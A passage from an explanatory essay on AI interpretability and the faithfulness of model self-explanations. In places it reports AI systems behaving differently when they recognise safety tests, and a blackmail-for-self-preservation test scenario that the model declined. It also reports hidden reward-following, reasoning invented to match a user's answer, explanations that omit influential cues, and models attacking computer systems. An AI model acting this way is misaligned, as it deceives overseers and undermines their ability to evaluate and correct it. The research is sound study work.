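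The researchers then tested the classifier on web pages about the two subjects, where it was right only 57.3% of the time. A version trained without many of the misleading words reached 69.0%, although it had done worse than the original on the held-back messages, at 88.6%. A developer comparing accuracy on those messages would have chosen the wrong version. People without any training in machine learning usually chose the right one after seeing explanations from both. In another experiment, people who also lacked this training deleted suspicious words from a classifier's vocabulary. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, the classifier was much more accurate on the web pages.

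In their best-known test, they deliberately built a bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies, using training pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with them:

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
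| Mentioned snow as a possible clue | 12 | 25 |

The students saw only a bad classifier, so the test doesn't show whether explanations would have made them distrust a good one. The shortcut was also easy to see. If the classifier had relied on a subtle difference in texture, the students might have learned very little from seeing the right patches highlighted.

These successes are compatible with the theorem because the explanation was only the first step. LIME suggested that "Posting" mattered, and the researchers confirmed the problem with new data and retraining. A suspicious explanation gives a developer a specific fault to test for, but a clean one is much weaker evidence, since Slack's model used race while its explanations hid it.

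Users seem to value the methods for this kind of work. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of the 34 respondents said explanations had helped their project significantly and 11 said moderately, though people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. Eight said they had either assumed the explanations were faithful or not checked.

Scientists face a further step, because they want to learn about nature rather than the model. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model doesn't justify a claim about how the phenomenon works. For example, a perfect explanation of the orbit network, which fits ellipses, would describe Kepler's method accurately but leave out gravity. Oh and Jin accept that such an explanation can suggest hypotheses,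 which then need outside evidence.

Post-hoc methods can also be better than asking a language model to explain itself. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared the two on deciding whether two records describe the same thing. When the models proposed their own counterfactuals by changing whole fields of a record, 63% to 81% of the changes altered the decision, compared with 82% to 100% for post-hoc methods and hybrids of the two.

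### Explanations with a stated range

Much of the team behind the theorem has since tried to fix the methods. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose that anyone who supplies an explanation should also state what users can safely conclude from it.

A bank might tell a 32-year-old applicant with $4,000 in her account that she would get a loan if she had $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. Her plan assumes that having more than $14,000 would also be enough, and that being 34 by then won't change the decision. Both assumptions can be false for a complicated model, even though the bank is right that she would get the loan today with $14,000.

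For a model trained on German credit records, the card contains advice for an applicant to open a savings account and deposit 100 marks. According to the card, this advice also holds for any larger amount and regardless of housing, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. The card also lists a change of job or in the number of dependants as something that might alter the decision. An ordinary counterfactual would contain only the advice about the 100 marks.

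A second card addresses a common misreading of SHAP. In one example, a heart disease model, the Shapley values for age are higher for older patients, so a doctor would naturally conclude that the predicted risk rises as a patient ages. But when the researchers increased one patient's age and changed nothing else, the predicted risk fell. Changing the age can also change the Shapley values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and a graph for age omits those changes. The card therefore adds the range of actual changes in the prediction when age varies among 50 similar patients. If the range is very wide, the doctor knows not to rely on the graph.

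The cards supply the kind of guarantee that the theorem requires, and they make useless explanations easier to recognise. But the loan model was a decision tree, whose boundaries are easy to calculate. Proving that no case within a region gets a different decision is much harder for a large network. The researchers have not yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings.

### Proposals to replace post-hoc explanation

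Other researchers want to stop explaining opaque models to users altogether. Afroogh and colleagues argue that an explanation simple enough for users will leave out or distort what a complex model does, while a faithful one will be too complicated to follow. They cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI system lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even with explanations, which didn't help the clinicians notice the bias.

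In place of explanations for users, they propose four things:

- Experts in each field would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify it if it passed.
- Researchers would develop standards for when an AI system's output counts as scientific knowledge.
- Designers would adapt systems to particular groups of users, often with an expert as intermediary.
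- Specialists would continue to study the inner workings of models, without presenting the results as explanations of the world.

The first proposal resembles London's argument that medical AI should be judged by trials. But checking predictions against recorded outcomes would not have exposed the asthma rule, so certification would also need experts to look for such rules.

In Leonelli's design, experts would specify in advance the Bayesian network that makes the decision. A language model would extract facts from a person's documents, and if those facts were inconsistent, the network would send the model back to check them. Officials would keep a record of each step for appeals and would have to approve any change to the network. Leonelli argues that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. This is a fair criticism of LIME's weighted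 sum, but not of every post-hoc method. For example, anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual explanation by entering the changed case.

Madsen and colleagues trace the problem to ordinary training, which rewards only good predictions, so nothing connects the output to variables people can read. An explanation method applied afterwards can't guarantee that such a connection exists. They propose building such variables into the model from the start, as they did with Steerling-8B's concept layer.

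Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, would keep post-hoc methods but change how researchers develop them. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method, but only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve and 11% as testing explanations on users. They want each new method to come with a precise goal, a claim that an experiment could refute, and a test of whether it helps particular people with a particular task. The 2016 experiment with wolves and huskies came close to this, because the researchers knew which shortcut the classifier used and could count how many students found it.

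## What researchers find when they look inside a network

LIME and SHAP change a network's inputs and record the outputs, without examining what happens in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a network's weights and internal activity to try to work out the algorithm it runs. If they succeed, people will have a true account of the process, which they can compare with the rule they hoped the network had learned.

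### Modular addition with waves

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out almost completely how a small transformer they had trained adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. Given 50 and 80, it should answer 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. Freeborn later demonstrated grokking on the same task.

A schoolchild would add the numbers and subtract 113. The network uses waves of the form cos(wx), where

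w = 2πk/113

and k is the number of complete waves that fit between 0 and 113. Nanda's network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All these waves repeat after 113 steps, so each has the same height at 130 as at 17, and the network never has to subtract anything. It works as follows:

1. For the inputs a and b, the network looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines them into waves for the sum. For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
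3. It gives every possible answer c, from 0 to 112, a score equal to the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five waves.
4. It chooses the c with the highest score.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at zero and after any whole number of turns. When c is 17, a + b − c is 113, which is a whole number of turns for every wave, so the score is 5. If the five waves count equally, three of the candidates score as follows:

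| Candidate answer | Score from the k = 14 wave alone | Score from all five waves |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.4 |

With only one wave, 25 would score almost as high as the right answer, 17, and a little noise could put 25 ahead. Using five waves helps because they all peak together only at 17.

The researchers found these waves in the network's weights and activity, then tested their account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five waves made the predictions clearly worse, while removing other frequencies did no harm. The waves also formed gradually, starting well before the network's accuracy on unseen pairs suddenly rose.

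The result is a fully stated rule. But the researchers already knew the task's rule and the trigonometry, and the network was tiny. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks with small design changes could learn a different algorithm for the same task, so knowing exactly what a network computes doesn't reveal how it does so.

### Arithmetic in language models

In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked for an algorithm in language models that do ordinary arithmetic. They mostly found what they called a "bag of heuristics", a collection of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit it.

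Suppose, for example, that a model has to calculate 226 − 68. One neuron raises the scores of all answers between 150 and 180, another raises those of answers ending in 8, and a third raises those of answers between 130 and 165. Only 158 has its score raised by all three, although none of them subtracts. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one kind of heuristic, accuracy fell on the problems where that heuristic applied. A model that works this way should make mistakes where its heuristics are sparse or conflict, whereas the wave method works equally well for every pair of numbers.

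The two explanations may be more compatible than they seem. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that some of the same language models represent numbers partly as waves and combine those waves much as Nanda's small network does. A wave that repeats every ten steps peaks at numbers with the same last digit. If that digit is 8, a neuron that follows the wave would look like a heuristic for answers ending in 8. Whether researchers find one rule or many can therefore depend partly on whether they describe a network's neurons or the patterns across them.

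### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In both arithmetic studies, people already knew how to do the task. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for something people did not know by studying AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player.

They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning something useful for a task with everything irrelevant removed. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected, and solved

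minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at each step along the lines. Here z is the network's activity for a position, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v, so minimising it sets most of them to zero. The resulting direction distinguishes the plan AlphaZero follows from plausible alternatives.

Many of these directions would represent concepts that chess players already knew or couldn't use, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in the network's activity during AlphaZero's own games but not during human games. They also used examples to try to teach each concept to another AI system that lacked it, and discarded the concept if the examples didn't help that system choose moves.

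In one of the resulting positions, most players would keep attacking on the king's side of the board by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side. According to its analysis, this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four of the world's best grandmasters, including former world champions, first chose moves without help in positions that involved each concept. They then studied AlphaZero's choices in typical examples and finally tried new positions. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often at the end than at the start, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind them.

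Four players are too few to show how large the effect is. Schut and colleagues compared the players only with their own earlier performance, so practice or easier positions in the last round could explain some of the improvement. The players' increased agreement with AlphaZero in selected positions also does not show that they would win more games.

Still, the study is good evidence that people can learn from an opaque system's internal knowledge without a stated rule, which weakens the critics' claim that they cannot learn from a system whose rules nobody can state. Schut and colleagues suspected that describing the new concepts might require new words, so they relied on the grandmasters' ability to generalise from examples. The players learned as apprentices do, by watching an expert. But a player who has picked up a concept this way can't check it the way a reader can check Rule 36 of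 MYCIN.

### Translating internal activity into text

Large language models are much harder to analyse than these systems, and recent tools are often meant to recover less than a complete algorithm. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses to translate the internal activity of its Claude models into English.

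The method uses two language models, which both begin as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h, the list of numbers that the original model computed at one layer for one token, and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training changes both of them to reduce the average of

‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

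The reasoning is that if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from a description, the description must contain much of the same information.

At first the verbalizer produced nonsense, so the researchers had another Claude model summarize the text leading up to each activation and trained both parts on those summaries. They measured reconstruction on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Training on the summaries brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

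A description can score well without being true, or even readable, because the formula requires neither. In principle, the two models could develop a private code that used, for instance, the order of the sentences to carry information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so a private code probably doesn't account for much of the score.

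False details are a more serious problem. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer wrongly described the text as citing a particular chronicle of the Joseon dynasty. A mistake like this can improve the score, because even the wrong chronicle helps the reconstructor identify the subject as Korean history. The researchers deleted individual claims and found that removing a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one, but removing a relevant false claim did more harm than removing an irrelevant false claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

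Anyone can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but no such check exists for a claim about what the model is computing. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* similarly points out that, in tests of the method, even a description that seems absurd may be true of the underlying computation. The researchers therefore trust broad themes more than details, especially when a theme recurs over several tokens, and try to confirm what they find by other means.

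One such case began when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly included the claim that the user was really a Russian speaker, even before the message contained any plausible clue. This led the team to suspect the training data, which they could check without relying on the descriptions. There they found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language.

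In another experiment, a user asked for a random odd number, but the instructions at the start of the conversation included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although it appeared in the descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activity at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description alone, because editing the descriptions changed the answers in the expected direction.

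Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used the method to look for signs that the model was treating safety tests as tests. A model that does this may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the descriptions called the situation "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that such signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In most of them, the model's written reasoning almost never mentioned a test.

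The researchers flagged a transcript if even one of 50 descriptions sampled from it mentioned a test, which could have produced many false alarms. But the same procedure flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Making the tests more realistic also reduced the number of flagged transcripts. The method therefore seems to detect something real about whole sets of transcripts, even though any single description may be wrong.

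In another trial, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents given the descriptions found the root cause more often than agents without them, and could do so without seeing the data that had caused the misbehaviour.

These results are useful, but they show what information is present at one point in a network, not how the network computes its answer. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activation that led to it, and that the verbalizer may invent the reasoning it is supposed to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions mainly to suggest hypotheses, much as Ribeiro's team used LIME.

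### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Many researchers had hoped to do for large models what Nanda's team did for modular addition. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal to a precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

The main obstacle seemed to be that single neurons had no clear meaning. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) explains the usual theory with three neurons. The first and second active together might mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". Using combinations this way, which researchers call superposition, lets a network represent far more concepts than it has neurons.

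Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and researchers then try to name what each direction represents. Early results on small models raised great hopes. But different teams produced different lists for the same model, and a direction that seemed to represent "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

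In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were disappointed by progress towards it, including their own. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers disabled one part of a network, other parts often compensated, which made it hard to tell what the disabled part had done. Most existing methods also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, such as long chains of reasoning by models that use tools.

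The team had also found it easy to make progress on the wrong measure. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed network activity, without learning whether they were useful. It had expected detectors built on them to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods usually worked better when researchers knew what they were looking for.

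The team's main example is an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour on a set of safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. This corrected the flaw in the tests and required very little understanding of how the model worked.

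Nanda and colleagues do not rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed with more time. They argue that it is one bet among several and that researchers should judge it by whether it helps with practical tasks. In an interview with Rob Wiblin earlier that year, Nanda had set a more modest target of detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time.

Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and partial explanations were urgently needed. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. The company also needed to investigate what had led models to attack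 real computer systems in several incidents. It now runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that demanding practical results within ten years discourages fundamental discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. This is a fair warning about neglecting basic research, but the two laboratories' experience is still evidence about the current state of the field. Both laboratories had the expertise, access to leading models and strong reasons to want a complete account, but neither obtained one.

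### One neuron, one job

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the idea that neurons are hard to read. He had helped establish that idea in a 2020 paper that described a neuron in an image network responding to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. His new essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the neuron responds to a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

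*I Can See Everything* quotes the essay's estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a pole. About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%.

He attributes most of the apparent confusion to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns during training to detect new patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would conclude that the neuron mixed unrelated things.

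In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. He calls the audit preliminary, and its significance depends on what counts as one main meaning. Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose. The tools and the standard both changed between the two figures, so they don't measure how much better people understand the model. A stricter test would be to give someone only a neuron's description and see how well they predict its activity on new text.

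Even perfect descriptions of individual neurons would leave much to explain. Nanda notes that a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a dangerous plan when it is active alongside one for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and far more of the larger combinations. Cammarata expects the work to get easier, because each neuron researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword.

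### If the account is a long list

If Cammarata is right and researchers eventually describe every neuron in a large model, the result might be an enormous list of heuristics with no short rule behind them. Each entry would be readable, and the list, together with the connections between neurons, could accurately describe the process. But it would not be a stated rule, because nobody could hold it in mind and apply it to a new case. Someone who read one description every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need more than 100 days to finish the list for GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by today's standards.

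A list of heuristics would mean different things for different tasks. Subtraction has a short rule, so a model that subtracts with a collection of heuristics has missed that rule and is likely to fail on some problems. Nobody knows a short rule for recognising faces or judging chess positions, and there may not be one. For those skills, a list of heuristics might be the best account anyone could give of how a network or a human expert does the task. It would be the kind of knowledge that the builders of expert systems tried to get from specialists, who couldn't put it into words.

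Software could also search such a list for entries that have nothing to do with the task, such as neurons in a pneumonia detector that respond to a hospital's metal markers. If one of KataGo's channels had carried the label "large groups that form a ring", somebody might have tested rings before an attacker found the weakness. But correcting a fault would be harder than deleting one of MYCIN's rules, because other parts of a network may compensate for the part that engineers remove. Engineers would also usually have to run the model to learn what thousands of heuristics do together in a new case.

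A long list also doesn't prove that no short rule exists. Someone who examined the neurons of Nanda's addition network one at a time would have seen each respond to many pairs of numbers with no obvious connection, and might have concluded that the network had memorised many separate cases. The researchers found the rule only when they described the activity as waves. They knew to try this because the task repeats every 113 steps, but for most skills nobody knows which description to try.

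## Can language models report the rules they follow?

Asking a language model how it reached an answer seems like an easier way to find the right description, and anyone can do it. But the reply describes the process only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computed.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares one such reply with the computation behind it. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

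The researchers also traced the model's internal activity during the sum and found no sign of carrying. Two paths ran in parallel:

1. One path worked roughly. It combined signals for "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92".
2. The other path worked out only the last digit. It combined "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "the sum ends in 5".

The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This is much like the bag of heuristics that Nikankin found in other language models.

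To check their account, the researchers suppressed the signal for "ends in 6". The rough path stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, although the same logic predicts 92. The tracing method also captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Still, the two paths have experimental support, while the only evidence for carrying is the model's own explanation.

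That explanation is a good justification, since anyone can use the carrying method to confirm that the answer is 95, but it is a false account of how the model reached the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn mental arithmetic without such a guide. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people's explanations of their own thinking arise in a similar way.

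### When the reasoning comes before the answer

Claude explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation could not affect the answer. Developers now train many models to write out their reasoning first, called a chain of thought. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next, so the steps can contribute to the answer.

Language models don't always report the rules they follow. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, researchers traced its internal computation and found that it computed the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. A harder problem required five times the cosine of 23,423, and the user said they had got 4. Claude could not work out the cosine, so it divided 4 by 5 and wrote down 0.8 as if it had calculated it. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's written steps changed to reach the new one. In the square root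 problem, Claude got the right result whatever the user suggested.

Tracing even a short prompt takes a few hours of human work, so researchers usually test faithfulness from the outside. They change a factor that affects the answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, did this in four steps:

1. They asked a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
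2. They asked again with a cue that pointed to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. They kept only the cases in which the model switched to that option.
4. A second language model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence. Merely repeating the cue did not count.

They compared three reasoning models, which developers had trained to solve problems through long chains of thought, with seven models that lacked this training. The table shows how often each acknowledged the cue:

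| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the right answer in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

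The version of DeepSeek without reasoning training acknowledged the professor only 7% of the time. Chua and Evans think the way developers reward models may explain the difference. DeepSeek-R1 mostly earned rewards for correct final answers, whatever its reasoning looked like. Developers of ordinary chat models often reward whole responses that a rater would like. When GPT-4o acted as the rater, it scored responses higher if they left out the cue, perhaps because they looked more confident. This evidence is indirect, since the real reward systems are not public.

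A model's explanation is certainly incomplete if it leaves out a cue that changed the answer, but even if it mentions the cue, the rest of the reasoning may be invented. Some of the switches are also due to chance, since models changed their answers 1% to 5% of the time even without a meaningful cue, compared with 10% to 30% with most of the cues.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a larger test of 12 newer reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The models followed a hint in more than 10,000 cases. According to one grader, Claude Sonnet 4, they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size was a weak predictor of this rate.

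But a second grading method gave an overall rate of 82.6%. It first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. For hints about a professor's opinion, the first method gave 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%, because the phrase search counted any mention of what the professor believed, while Claude had to judge whether the answer depended on it. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh under Claude's grading and first under the second method. A rate of faithfulness therefore means little without the grading rule, and rates from different studies are hard to compare.

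Whether people notice a hint's influence also depends on which text they read. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In another 11.8%, they appeared in neither. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have missed the hint's role in about two thirds of the cases. Nobody had asked the models to list their influences in the answer, so these omissions aren't necessarily concealment.

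### Training models to describe themselves

Models may learn to explain themselves by imitating people. Developers could instead train them on facts about their own behaviour, but the training changes that behaviour, so the facts go out of date. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) investigates what a model does when this happens.

They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and asked it how its answer would change if someone removed a cue from the question. The correct replies came from running the original model with and without the cue. Training then minimised

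error in the explanations + λ × change in behaviour

where λ sets the penalty for answering ordinary questions differently from before. The penalty reduced the drift but did not eliminate it. For example, the original model might have answered A with a hint and B without it, while the trained model answered B both times. A model that had merely memorised its lessons would still report that removing the hint changes the answer.

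The trained model described its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour. When the two called for different explanations, its explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on multiple-choice questions with hints. The figure was 82% when the model judged whether people in online stories, framed in the first or third person, had behaved badly. It was only 63% when the model predicted whether a user's stated role would affect its refusal of a request. With λ set to zero, the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new.

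Guo and colleagues also copied the model's internal activity on one question into its processing of another. Copies that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the explanation had come to depend on some of the same computation as the answer. The explanations were very limited, though, because the researchers chose the hint and the model only had to say whether removing it would change the answer, and to what. Such an explanation can show that a hint matters without showing how the model answers the question when there is no hint.

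### A rule that a model learned and then stated

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, came closer to having a model report a whole rule. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, chooses between washing machines according to noise, price and three other features. Each character follows a formula:

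U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅

Each x is a feature on a scale from 0 to 1, each p is the weight the character gives that feature, and the character picks the machine with the higher U. If the weights were −2 for noise, −1 for price and 0 for the other features, a quiet, expensive machine (noise 0.2, price 0.9) would score −1.3 and beat a louder, cheaper one (noise 0.7, price 0.3), which would score −1.7.

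The researchers set the weights at random, so the model couldn't guess them from common sense. They trained it only on the choices, and never showed it the weights or an example of someone describing them. Then, in separate conversations, they asked the model to state the weights and compared its reports with the weights that best fitted its actual choices.

| | Early in training | Later in training |
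|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the weights behind its choices with the true weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of the weights it reported with those behind its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model thus learned to make good choices long before it could report how it made them, and it became able to do so without any training in self-report.

An accurate report might be a lucky match, or something the model learned separately. Atkinson and colleagues therefore also require the report to come from the process it describes. To test this, they made 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on the choices of one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. They then measured how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of contributions, the similarity between the two tasks averaged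 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others.

How accurately a model reports its knowledge seems to depend on where in the network that knowledge is located. In the accurate models, choosing and reporting both relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49, perhaps too late for the reporting process to use. An experiment on a smaller model supports this explanation. Qwen3-14B could not report its weights accurately after the researchers trained all 40 layers, but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

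The five weights count as a stated rule because a person can apply them to two new washing machines and check the choice. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn a rule from examples alone and then state it. But the researchers had specially trained the model and planted a rule short enough to state. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well but could not report the weights, even though the rule was equally simple.

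### Noticing a change inside

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) examined whether ordinary models can detect that someone has altered their computation, a much less demanding task than reporting a rule. Lindsey had earlier inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity and found that the model sometimes reported something unusual and occasionally named the concept. Other researchers pointed out that such an insertion might just make a model more likely to answer yes.

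Ferrara guarded against this with sham runs, in which the model faced the same questions but nobody had altered anything. A model that always reports a change detects every real one but is wrong in every sham run, so its AUC is 0.5. Eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters scored 0.5007, which is no better than guessing.

However, the models' internal activity did contain information about the changes. In two of the models, a simple probe of this activity could tell altered runs from sham runs with accuracies of 95.8% and 75%. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned for the task correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs in a test. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but stated lower confidence when its activity had been altered. Its confidence alone distinguished altered runs from sham runs with an AUC of 0.647.

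So these models had the information but did not report it until they were trained to. This favours methods that read a model's activity directly, such as natural language autoencoders, over asking the model. The result may not hold for larger models. The largest one tested here was half the size of the model that learned to report its characters' preferences. Also, nothing in ordinary training prepares a model to detect an artificial disturbance, so a model that fails at this task might still explain some of its decisions correctly.

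### Reports that follow the wording

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) used an impossible task to expose a different weakness in larger commercial models. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a program that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, they also had to rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

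The models could use a tool described as clearing their internal caches and resetting them to a neutral state. It only returned a message that the reset was complete. After a model used it, its next rating was 1.17 points lower on average, although the task was as hopeless as before. The drop ranged from 0.38 points for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were already low, to 1.52 for Gemini. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect in every model and none in Claude.

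Most of the effect came from the description. When Szeider kept it but made the returned message neutral, ratings still fell by 1.29 points. In another version, the instructions warned the models that such language was cosmetic and told them to report only on their progress. The effect persisted in at least two of the four models.

Szeider does not assume that the models feel anything, and accepts that the ratings might accurately track some internal state that the description itself changes, much as a person who takes a sugar pill may truly feel better. Even then, the ratings would be a poor guide to how the task is going. The experiment shows that large models, without special training, can change what they report about themselves because of a few words that have no bearing on the facts. It doesn't show that the reasons they give for decisions shift as easily, because it tested only reports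 of a state.

### Using an explanation as an argument

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models' explanations of their own answers can be valuable even though they may not be faithful to how the models reached those answers. It argues that people should treat these explanations as arguments to evaluate. For example, a model might set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. The doctor needs to check whether the evidence is real and supports the diagnosis, which doesn't require knowing how the model came up with it.

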